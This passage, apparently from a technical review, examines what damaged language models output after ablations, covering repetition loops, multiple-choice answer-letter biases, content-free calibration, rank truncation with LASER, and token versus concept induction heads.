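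A knockout could create the same situation by removing the information that distinguishes one context from another. Nobody has yet shown that this causes the loops in damaged models, but it would explain why a model can loop without its internal state being incoherent.

Other loops start from a small accidental bias in the trained model. In a second task, five paths were equally common in the training data, so there was no preference to learn. The trained model still gave some paths slightly higher probability, and it tended to favour the same one each time it returned to the choice. With greedy decoding, it took the same few paths repeatedly and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent with sampling. Its favourite path therefore did not reflect a base-rate prior.

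### Separating loops from gibberish

Full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, provide a natural experiment. Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied two of them, Moshi and PersonaPlex, in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*. To limit memory use, both models store internal states for only about the last four minutes. Once this store is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. In conversations lasting tens of minutes, the models eventually repeated themselves, fell silent or produced gibberish.

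The gibberish came from losing the first entry. All of the test runs produced gibberish without that entry, and none did when the researchers kept it and let the models discard the rest as usual. Keeping a different early entry instead did not reliably prevent the gibberish. At least in Moshi's published finetuning code, every training example begins with an empty store, so the first entry is always available during training. Discarding it puts the model in a state outside its training distribution, and the gibberish is an artifact of that state.

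Repetition had a different cause from gibberish. Gibberish began later when the store was larger, but the timing of repetition showed no consistent relation to the store's size. PersonaPlex's loops grew out of words it was already using more and more often. When the researchers inserted "purple" into a model's recent output, the model used the word more often, and more insertions had a stronger effect. Keeping the first entry and penalising recently used words reduced the share of conversations with sustained repetition from 65 percent to zero in Moshi and from 90 to 2.5 percent in PersonaPlex.

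Loops can also follow internal disruption when no weights are missing. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Tokens Are Anchors* that some models that generate many tokens in parallel became repetitive when they reused old internal states to save time. Repetition alone therefore can't show whether a knockout has created an off-distribution state.

### Reading a loop

When a damaged model falls into a loop, its probabilities are most informative before the loop starts, when they depend on the prompt and the damage. Once the loop begins, they also depend on the repeated text, which may have started from a slight preference or by chance. Researchers can record the probabilities at the first token and compare them with the unigram distribution or with a specific partial-information prior. They can also sample many separate responses to see whether the same one keeps appearing without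 a loop to sustain it.

The content of a loop can help reveal a model's priors, but it matters whether that content came from the prompt. "The boy is pushing the girl" did, so Gemma was copying information that survived the damage rather than showing what it would write without any. In another test, Gemma lost a key matrix and began describing the scene, then wrote "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request." That sentence wasn't in the prompt and presumably comes from training to refuse harmful requests. It could be a trained default, but one example can't establish that the damage removed a signal that normally prevents refusals.

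Changing how the model chooses tokens is another way to separate the loop from the effect of the damage. Roll and colleagues tested 25 combinations of temperature and repetition penalty on Gemma. Loops after gate damage were common at low temperatures without a penalty, but disappeared at a temperature of 0.7 with a moderate penalty. Gate damage still led to more off-topic responses than key damage in 24 of the 25 combinations. This off-topic drift doesn't depend on the loop, so it is a better place to look for a prior.

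## Answer letters and numbers after task heads are removed

Multiple-choice tests should be among the easiest places to read a fallback output, because the first token is the whole answer and so loops are not a problem. But researchers who remove parts of a model and then run these tests usually report only how far accuracy falls, not what the model answered instead.

### Five heads that mathematics depends on

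Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for attention heads that matter for one skill but not for others. They chose 100 different sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, each containing about 2 percent of the model's 1,024 heads. For each set, they set those heads to zero and measured accuracy on 100 school math word problems from GSM8K. They then used regression to estimate each head's effect, assuming that effects add up and that only a few heads matter.

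Removing the five heads with the largest estimated effects cut accuracy on the full test from 78.5 to 37.8 percent. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by only one percentage point.

| Knockout in Llama-3.1-8B | Change on GSM8K (points) | Change on simple arithmetic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics heads, zero ablation | −40.6 | −60.2 |
| Five mathematics heads, mean ablation | −36.3 | −55.4 |
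| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 |

Mean ablation does nearly as much harm as zero ablation, so the model must depend mainly on how these heads' outputs vary from one problem to the next. By contrast, Sun and colleagues could replace massive activations with their averages without hurting performance.

Two of the five heads account for most of the loss. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found these two heads, one of which tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. The knockout therefore probably hides the numbers from later layers, and the model might fall back on a partial-information prior. If it lost only the second number in "47 + 38", a good guess would be somewhat more than 47, though it might just copy 47. If it lost both, it might give a number that is common in answers generally. All of these answers are wrong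 and would score the same, and Bair and colleagues give no examples of what the model wrote after this knockout.

They do describe outputs for what they call universal heads, which affect many skills. With one such head in the second layer removed, the model often repeated a sentence from its own reasoning on GSM8K. On one programming test it wrote the same prime-checking function whatever the task, and on another it wrote rows of backticks. On multiple-choice tests it gave every option an extremely low probability.

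In another test, they counted the swear words in replies to 12 prompts, such as a parent asking which words to keep a child from using. Removing a single head reduced the count by 82 percent. The count would fall if the damaged model refused to answer, listed milder words or changed the subject, so the drop alone doesn't show what the model did instead.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a test has four options, A to D, and each is correct equally often. A model that always answers A scores 25 percent, and so does one that guesses evenly. The distribution of answers distinguishes them. Its entropy, in bits, is

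H(q) = −Σ q(a) log₂ q(a)

where q(a) is the probability of answer a. Always answering A has an entropy of 0 bits, while an even spread over four letters has 2 bits.

This can be calculated for the average distribution over all questions or for each question separately, and both are useful:

| Behaviour | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of the average distribution (bits) | Average entropy per question (bits) |
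|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct and certain | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Always A | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Even guess on every question | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent for A to D on every question | 25 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Certain of a letter unrelated to the correct one, evenly spread | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Unreadable text | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The difference between the last two columns is the mutual information between question and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on the question. If a model has fallen back on a fixed answer prior, the difference is zero, because the model gives the same distribution for every question. The fifth row shows a different kind of failure, in which the model still responds to something in the question or to something that the knockout inserted.

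Probabilities are a better basis for these figures than the letters a model outputs. A damaged model that gives A a slightly higher probability than the other letters on every question could output only A, much as opt-13b output only "I". Its outputs would have an entropy of 0 bits, even though the letters have nearly equal probabilities.

Unreadable text scores 0 only if the researchers read what the model writes. Many tests instead count the listed option with the highest probability as the answer, however low that probability is. Llama-3.1-8B without the universal head described above scored 23 percent on MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The model had stopped assigning much probability to the listed options, although its score resembled guessing among them. This format collapse is detectable only from the options' total probability.

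Format can affect the scores of intact models too. Bair and colleagues report 82.6 percent on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B but only 45.8 percent for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so it may write its answers in a form that the scoring misses. If so, a knockout that changes the form of an answer could be mistaken for one that removes mathematical ability.

### Separate parts for the format and the letter

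Circuit studies suggest that a model can lose the ability to pick the correct letter and still answer in the right format. The first detailed study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), examined Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. It also tested smaller versions on artificial questions that asked only which option matched a given word. The smaller models' average loss equalled the entropy of an even choice among four letters (2 bits, or 1.39 in natural-log units). They had learned to answer with one of the four letters but couldn't tell which was correct.

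The loss is more informative than accuracy here because it rules out a strong preference for one letter. A model that assigned 97 percent probability to A and 1 percent to each of the other letters would also have 25 percent accuracy, but its loss would be about 3.46. An even guess is also the best constant prediction on a balanced test.

On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent when it had to give a letter and 32 percent when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the text of each option. On some questions, then, it assigned the highest probability to the correct text but gave the wrong letter.

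In the full model, 45 parts (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) accounted for 80 percent of the direct contributions in favour of the correct letter. "Correct letter" heads attend to the label of the right option and raise that letter's logit. They rely on earlier heads that gather information from the option's text. Other heads mostly attend to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct, and many of the feed-forward layers favour one or two letters. Removing only the correct letter heads could therefore expose a preference that these other parts contribute to. Lieberum and colleagues didn't test this, because they used resample ablation, which gave the model another question's answer rather than none.

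Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar division in smaller open models. In OLMo 7B Instruct, feed-forward layers raised the logits of all four letters about equally, while a few attention heads distinguished between them. Removing those heads might leave the model choosing evenly among A to D, while removing the feed-forward layers might make it stop answering with letters.

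Wiegreffe and colleagues also found evidence that models learn to expect the labels A to D. They labelled the options Q, Z, R and X and converted the residual stream after each layer directly into probabilities, which amounts to zero-ablating all the later layers. In the middle layers of OLMo and Qwen2.5-1.5B, A to D received noticeable probability even though the prompt didn't use them as labels, so the expectation must come from training. The models switched abruptly to the correct labels at layers 29 and 23 respectively. Qwen also showed an early preference for A on ordinary questions, which the researchers suggest may reflect how common that token is.

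*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies "decision heads" in four model families. These heads attend mainly to the text of the options, whereas Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the labels. Removing either kind could reduce accuracy to 25 percent, but the model would lose different information in each case.

Bair and colleagues may have found heads that affect only the use of letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head from the first layer reduced accuracy from 60.4 to 23.7 percent on MMLU and to about 25 percent on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, stayed at about 46 percent. The usual versions of MMLU and WMDP require a letter as the answer, while the usual version of ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities of the options' text. The damaged model may therefore retain the knowledge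 needed to answer, like the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Bair and colleagues suggest that such heads are specific to a format. They don't report which letters the model chose, so it isn't clear whether it spread its answers evenly, settled on one letter or stopped favouring letters.

### GPT-2's preference for A

Some intact models have a strong bias toward one answer letter. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) gave GPT-2 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and kept only those for which A was wrong. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6 to 100 percent of them, depending on the dataset. The figures were 81.5 to 97.4 percent for GPT-2 Medium, 32.1 to 63.0 percent for Small and 17.0 to 98.0 percent for XL. The bias persisted when the questions consisted of random characters or random words, especially in the two largest models, so it doesn't depend on the content of the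 questions.

They traced part of the bias to single neurons in late feed-forward layers. They multiplied the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. In GPT-2 Large, one vector promotes "A", "An" and fragments such as "Aires". In GPT-2 Medium, the main vector promotes "a", "an", "another", "something" and "the".

The second list suggests another explanation for the bias. "A" is also an English article, and many written answers begin with it, so GPT-2 may be starting a sentence rather than choosing the first option. A always labels the first option in these tests, so the bias may also be toward that position. Listing the options in the order D, C, B, A would separate the position from the letter, and labeling them Q, Z, R and X would remove the article.

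Li and Gao then edited the vectors, subtracting the direction for "A" and adding eight times the direction for the correct letter. Accuracy rose to 100 percent in many cases. This shows that changing one vector can change the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model would have answered correctly without the bias. The edit appears to supply the correct letter, so a model that couldn't answer the questions could also score 100 percent. Setting the vector to zero and recording the new distribution of letters would be more informative.

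### Asking a question with no content

Researchers can measure an answer prior without damaging the model. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues replaced the input in a prompt with a string containing no relevant information, such as "N/A". One prompt contained a negative and a positive film review with their labels, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 percent, although "N/A" supports neither label.

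They used this measurement to correct the model's answers. If p(a) is the probability of answer a for a real input and p_cf(a) is its probability for the content-free input, the corrected answer is the one with the largest value of

p(a) / p_cf(a)

If the model gives "Positive" a 60 percent probability for a real review, dividing each answer's probability by its probability without any review gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". The corrected answer is "Negative" because the review made "Positive" less likely. On a set of news articles with four possible topics, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9 to 73.9 percent with no examples in the prompt.

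The measured prior depends on the whole prompt. After three positive examples and then a negative one, a smaller GPT-3 model answered "Negative" almost 90 percent of the time. Other preferences come from pretraining. When sorting articles into 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to favor categories with common names. In knockout terms, this is a partial-information prior, because the model still has the instructions, the examples and the list of possible answers.

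No placeholder string is entirely free of content. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, correcting with "N/A" raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.5 to 74.2 percent, while "the" gave 69.1 and a string of random letters gave 79.3. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a clearer failure in tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards saying that the second follows from the first, presumably because it treats the match as evidence. Averaging over several placeholders reduces this risk.

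Content-free prompts provide a baseline for knockouts. If removing a head exposes the model's answer prior, the damaged model's distribution over letters should be close to the intact model's on content-free questions in the same format. If the intact model gives A 30 percent on those questions and the damaged model gives it 99 percent, the knockout has done more than remove the effect of the question's content.

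### Layers that track the prior

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to tasks with exact answers. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to count repeated letters, decode words whose letters had all been shifted, and form acronyms. The model often gave a more common answer than the correct one. When counting, it favoured multiples of ten and was never right for most other lengths, although the test included every length from 1 to 100 equally often.

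To measure the prior, Zhang and colleagues asked the model to guess the answer before it saw the input. They then gave it the real input, converted the residual stream after each layer into logits, and checked whether the logits ranked the possible answers in a similar order to the guess. In most layers, the two rankings were significantly correlated on either nearly all the questions or almost none. They conclude that only some layers encode the prior.

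This pattern may be less sharp than it looks, because the decoding task used as many as 10,000 words, and with that many data points a correlation of only 0.02 is statistically significant. A layer could therefore be counted as tracking the prior on every question even if its relationship to the prior is weak. The correlation also doesn't show that the layer causes the model to prefer common answers.

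The attempts to change the model's answers are more informative:

| Accuracy (%) | Counting | Decoding | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
| One layer finetuned | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The added instruction contains nothing about the correct answers, so the gains in counting and acronyms suggest the model already had useful information that its prior was overriding. Finetuning is weaker evidence because it can teach the task. To limit this, the researchers tested the model only on answers that hadn't appeared in the finetuning data. Finetuning also helped less on multiplication and on writing a letter a given number of times, where the researchers expected the prior to have little influence.

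The researchers also tried removing the residual-stream direction for word frequency. Accuracy was 19.8 percent on counting and 6.7 percent on acronyms, and they judged the method a failure. The model's preference for 20 or 30 is more specific than a preference for common tokens, since a unigram prior would favour "the" over any number. This preference depends on the model encoding that the answer should be a count.

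The same kind of guess could help interpret the removal of Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics heads. Researchers could ask the intact model for the answer to a GSM8K problem without showing it the problem, then compare these guesses with the damaged model's wrong answers. They could also change each number in a problem separately. If the wrong answers still changed with the first number but not the second, the damaged model would be using the information it had left.

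## Factual answers that appear when feed-forward layers are trimmed

If a prior can override what a model knows, as Llama 3's seemed to do when it counted letters, removing the part that supplies the prior should improve the model's answers. The best-known example comes from Sharma, Ash and Misra's *The Truth is in There* (2023). They used a method they call LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) to trim a single weight matrix in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and its accuracy on a test of facts rose from 13.1 to 24.0 percent without further training.

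### Keeping the largest pieces of a matrix

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by its singular value σ, and writes the result along another direction u. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest, and low-rank truncation keeps only the first k. No matrix with only k pieces is closer to W.

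Suppose a matrix has two pieces, with singular values of 10 and 1. An input that lies equally along v₁ and v₂ gives 10u₁ + u₂, and truncating the matrix to its larger piece leaves 10u₁, which is nearly the same. But an input that lies entirely along v₂ gives u₂ before truncation and zero afterwards. A piece with a small singular value can therefore matter a great deal for some inputs.

Sharma and colleagues tried LASER with many combinations of layer, matrix and number of pieces kept. They chose the best combination using a fifth of each test and measured accuracy on the rest, so the gains don't simply come from picking the luckiest of many attempts. For GPT-J on CounterFact, which asks for facts such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue (French), the best choice was the input matrix of the last feed-forward layer, with 1 percent of its pieces kept, or about 40 out of 4,096.

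| Accuracy (%), intact → trimmed | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (true or false) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA (true or false) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
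| Gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |

On CounterFact, trimming GPT-J's attention matrices helped much less, and trimming its early feed-forward layers did harm. Most of the facts that GPT-J recovered rarely appear in its training data. Trimming also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0.

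### What the deleted pieces produce

On questions that only the trimmed model answered correctly, intact GPT-J often gave a common word such as "a", "the" or "of". To see what the deleted pieces contribute, Sharma and colleagues kept only those pieces, which have small singular values. On these questions, the model then gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. As the researchers restored the pieces with larger singular values, its answers changed to common words.

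They suggest that the two sets of pieces favour conflicting answers, and that a common word wins when the answers clash. Some invented logits show how this could happen:

| | French | German | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pieces | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Small pieces | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Both together | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Neither set of pieces would produce "the" on its own. Logits don't add up this neatly in GPT-J, because a nonlinear function follows the trimmed matrix, but the example shows that the common word the intact model produces doesn't have to be stored in the deleted pieces.

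Other results make the small pieces look less special. Deleting the whole layer also improved the answers, though less than truncation did. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without any decomposition, brought a similar improvement. The rest of the model was still running in all these experiments, so a wrong language could have come from other layers.

Common words can't explain every gain in the table. On the biography tests, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the listed labels, so a word like "the" could not be chosen. GPT-J became much better at choosing between "male" and "female", but its loss on that test rose from 3.86 to 4.20, so it typically gave the correct label a lower probability than before.

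### "The" against "Spain"

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation for the common words. They argue that feed-forward layers tend to learn distributional associations, which predict the next token from the last one alone, as when "the" follows "in" or "to". They argue that attention specialises in in-context reasoning, which combines several tokens that may be far apart. They count recalling a fact as reasoning because the model has to combine a subject with a relation. Other researchers, however, often describe feed-forward layers as where models store facts.

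Their main example is the prompt "Madrid is located in". They gave it to Pythia-1B before and after truncating the input matrix of its last feed-forward layer:

| Next token | Intact | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Some of this change is automatic, because probabilities must add up to 1. The two articles together fell from 0.568 to 0.029. If truncation had done nothing else, every other token would have become 2.25 times as likely, and "Spain" would have reached 0.18. "Southern" and "northern" did roughly double, but "Spain" rose to 0.30. The truncation therefore also favoured the factual answer over the other non-article tokens.

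However, the intact model's continuation, "the north of Spain", names the right country even though it misplaces the city. Chen and colleagues also note that the intact model answers "Spain" when given the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". The model could therefore produce the fact without trimming, and the word "the" only delayed it.

LASER's largest relative gain on a test of world knowledge was GPT-J's on CounterFact. GPT-J had to give its answer in one token, so any reply beginning with "the" counted as wrong. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens and got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in them, and it gained only 2 percentage points. The models differ in other ways, but some of GPT-J's improvement probably comes from giving the answer sooner.

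Predicting "the" after "in" is a partial-information prior based only on the last word. But this one prompt can't rule out a base-rate prior, because "the" is also the most common word in English. A test with 30 prepositions supports the last-word explanation. Pythia models ranked "the" among their top predictions after these words within about ten training steps. The correct answers to the Madrid prompt and the indirect object test became likely only much later.

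### A task with a built-in prior

To study the division under controlled conditions, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of characters. One character, the trigger, appears repeatedly. The researchers choose a correct character at random for each sequence, and either that character or a noise token follows each trigger, with equal probability. The sequence ends with a trigger, and the model must predict the next character. It can find the correct character only by looking at what followed earlier triggers, but the noise token is the same in every sequence.

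The intact model gave the noise token a probability of about 50 percent, as it should. After the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, it gave the correct character a probability of about 98 percent. The model's second attention layer had learned to attend to correct characters that followed a trigger and to ignore noise tokens in the same position.

Removing the *first* feed-forward layer had the opposite effect, and the model mostly predicted noise. The prior remains in the output after one knockout and disappears after the other, so a researcher needs to compare the damaged model's output with the intact model's to see it in both cases. The intact model's answer can already be partly or entirely the prior. Macocco and colleagues found a similar pattern with outlier dimensions. Keeping only those dimensions produced common words, and deleting them made common words rarer.

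The location of the prior also depends on the network's design. When the second feed-forward layer was a simple linear map, removing either layer improved the predictions, and removing the first improved them more. Depth also matters in full-sized models, since Gemma 3 wrote "the" repeatedly when its first feed-forward layer added nothing.

The 98 percent is an improvement only on sequences without noise, which the researchers used for testing. The model had trained on sequences where noise was the right prediction half the time. On those training sequences, the best possible loss is ln 2, or 0.69, while a model that gives noise a probability of at most 2 percent has a loss of at least 1.97. The same trade-off may explain why GPT-J's perplexity is slightly higher after trimming, since "the" is often the next word in real text.

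### Why the feed-forward layer learns it first

Chen and colleagues explain the division by the first step of training. They analyse a simpler model that has one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both starting at zero. Let N be the number of ordinary tokens, α the probability of noise after a trigger, and η a layer's learning rate. After one step on enough examples, the lead that each layer gives the noise token over its rivals is approximately

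feed-forward layer: η × α
attention layer: η × α / N

With 65 characters, a noise probability of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the leads are 0.5 and about 0.008. The feed-forward layer directly receives the last token, which in this task is always the trigger. Noise follows the trigger half the time and any particular character follows it less than 1 percent of the time, so training consistently pushes the same weights towards noise. The attention layer initially averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal. It needs a number of examples roughly proportional to N to learn the association reliably, whereas the feed-forward layer needs only a few. By the time attention begins to specialise, the feed-forward layer already predicts the noise, and the strongest remaining signal points to the correct character.

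The argument applies only partly to real text, where the noise token corresponds to "the", the most common word. One of their derivations of why attention avoids the noise token assumes that noise is rarer than other tokens, and they say it would give the opposite result if noise were more common.

In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) extend the theory beyond the first step, showing that the same division persists after enough training in a similar one-layer model. However, they assume a convenient form for the attention weights and prove that ordinary gradient descent doesn't always find it.

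Chen and colleagues also explain why truncation might remove a prior. In a simplified model of attention without a feed-forward layer, they prove that the noise association ends up in the piece with the smallest singular value. Deleting that piece leaves the correct answers. The proof covers only two ordinary tokens, but their experiments show the same pattern with more.

### Gains that depend on the format

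These are early results on models that are now old, and later work suggests that the form of the question explains much of the benefit. Chen and colleagues had already seen signs of this on the GSM8K math problems. Truncation raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it from 82.7 to 82.3 percent when there were eight. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 with eight. Worked examples show a model how to answer, so they may already provide most of truncation's benefit.

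Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, including one of LASER's inventors, found in *Compress to Impress* (2025) that 100 examples are often enough to choose which matrix to trim. On CounterFact, trimming the matrix chosen this way raised GPT-J's accuracy to 23.2 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for the full search. They conclude that the choice depends on the prompts' style, which is similar throughout a test, rather than on the individual facts.

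Sreeram and colleagues' largest improvement over LASER may not involve reasoning. It came on the epistemic reasoning test, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. A version of LASER that separately trims blocks of a matrix raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.1 to 62.9 percent. The test has only two labels, and those figures add up to exactly 100. A model that switched from always giving one label to always giving the other would produce the same result. Intact RoBERTa, a very different model, also scored 37.1 percent. The distribution of answers would show whether GPT-J had made this switch, but the researchers report only accuracy.

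### When trimming removes the facts

Trimming can also destroy factual knowledge. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) includes a baseline that truncates matrices at a fixed rate instead of choosing a rate for each one. Removing 10 percent of the parameters this way cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 26.0 to 3.4 percent. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that the smallest tenth of singular values is surprisingly important in some feed-forward matrices, so the deleted pieces can't all be noise.

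Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found nearly the reverse of LASER's result. They sorted the components of feed-forward matrices in OLMo-2 7B by how sharply the average loss changes when each is altered, then removed those that affected the loss least from three late layers. The model kept 74 to 86 percent of its original accuracy on questions it had to answer from memory, and 93 to 99 percent when the prompt contained the relevant text. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a drop of 78 percent on naming companies' chief executives, and hardly changed on some common types of fact.

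The two results can both be right. Merullo and colleagues chose their edit to stop the model reciting memorised text, whereas LASER searches for edits that improve performance on a test. A rare fact gives its answer only a small advantage, so that answer would be the first to benefit when an edit removes a competing common word and the first to vanish when an edit damages the fact itself. Merullo and colleagues also mention that low-rank truncation can make a model leave out function words, which fits the idea that truncation weakens the preference for "the".

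Evidence from other models doesn't support a general rule that late feed-forward layers suppress correct answers in favor of common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that common tokens dominate a model's early guesses, which later layers refine. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) checked whether late feed-forward layers suppress the correct answer in a classification task and found that they tended to promote it. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), removing selected groups of feed-forward layers affected factual words more than function words.

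*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests the frequency explanation most directly, using questions that models get wrong even though their internal states contain the answer. Removing the direction associated with word frequency from the final state shifted the models towards rarer words, but recovered the correct answer in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures, compared with 0.5 to 2.1 percent for an equally large random change. In Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction worked no better than the random change.

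Late layers can override a correct answer with something other than a common word. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced wrong counts to single feed-forward layers near the end of several models. In one case, both zero and mean ablation moved the output towards the correct count, so the effect is less likely to be an artifact of the replacement method. In another, zeroing a layer that contributed to the error changed the model's answer from 8 to 16 on longer inputs, where the correct answer was 10.

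## Paraphrase and invented answers when copying heads are removed

Trimming GPT-J let it output facts that the rest of the model could already supply. Similarly, when researchers remove the attention heads that copy text, the model may still write a fluent response that fits the prompt, because it has learned more than one way to use what it reads. Partial-information priors are also easier to check in this case than usual, since separate experiments can show what information the remaining route carries.

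### Two ways to copy a word

Much of the copying in language models depends on *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a model reads "waxwing" as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". At "ax", a head in an earlier layer records in the residual stream that the previous token was "w". When "w" appears again, an induction head uses that record to attend to "ax" and raises the logit for "ax". This works equally well on random strings, because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

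*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how much a model relies on induction heads when it repeats a list. With 50 induction heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability that it followed one item with the next was 0.28, compared with 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that besides token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, language models have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. The title refers to a theory that people can read either by sounding out letters or by recognising whole words. Damage to the sounding-out route would explain deep dyslexia. In 1966, psychologists described a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

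To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues gave a model random tokens followed by a word or name such as "waxwing", then repeated the sequence as far as "w". In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the first version, at the last token before the repeated "w", and inserted it at the same position in the second. A head that copies only the next token would make "w" more likely. They instead measured the effect on "ax", one token further on:

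concept score = average of [P(second token) with the inserted output − P(second token) without it]

For token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the next token. The attention patterns fit the two roles. When Llama-2-7B is about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attend to the first piece of the word and its concept heads to the last, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

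Single heads have tiny effects on this measure. Llama-2-7B's strongest concept head raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, and the next strongest raised it by about a tenth of that. Removing whole groups of heads is therefore a more convincing test.

### Removing one route at a time

Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, using averages over 1,024 documents of ordinary text. The models had to complete a second list of ten words that matched the first, for example with English translations of French words. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

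| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translate into English | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Copy English words | Little change | Little change |

Each knockout harmed a task that the other spared, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. General damage can't explain both results, though it could have if only translation had suffered, since translation might just be the more fragile task. Copying English words survived either knockout because either route can do it. In that case the fallback output is identical to the normal output, so a researcher who saw only the accuracy might conclude that neither set of heads was involved.

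The separation was weaker for single-token words, and it was less clean in two of the models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia trained on far less text than the other models.

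*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested the same two routes in a task where models must use the right pronoun for a person. Removing just 11 concept heads cut accuracy to 16 percent in two OLMo models. But in Llama-3.1-8B, removing concept heads did no more harm than removing random ones, which suggests its concept route is spread over more heads.

### From copying to paraphrase

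Feucht and colleagues also asked the damaged models to copy whole passages. One was a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". With 32 of its 1,024 heads removed, all of them token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased the sentence. It left out "not without pleasure", changed "comments to" to "comments on", and replaced "in many cases" with "many times". It kept the unusual phrases "opalescent light" and "fiery orb".

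This looks like a partial-information prior, in which the meaning survives and the model fills in wording that is likely given that meaning. The changes fit this account, since "comments on his lines" is more ordinary English than Nabokov's version. Copying a single English word leaves less room for such changes because its meaning usually suggests one obvious spelling, while a sentence can be worded in many ways.

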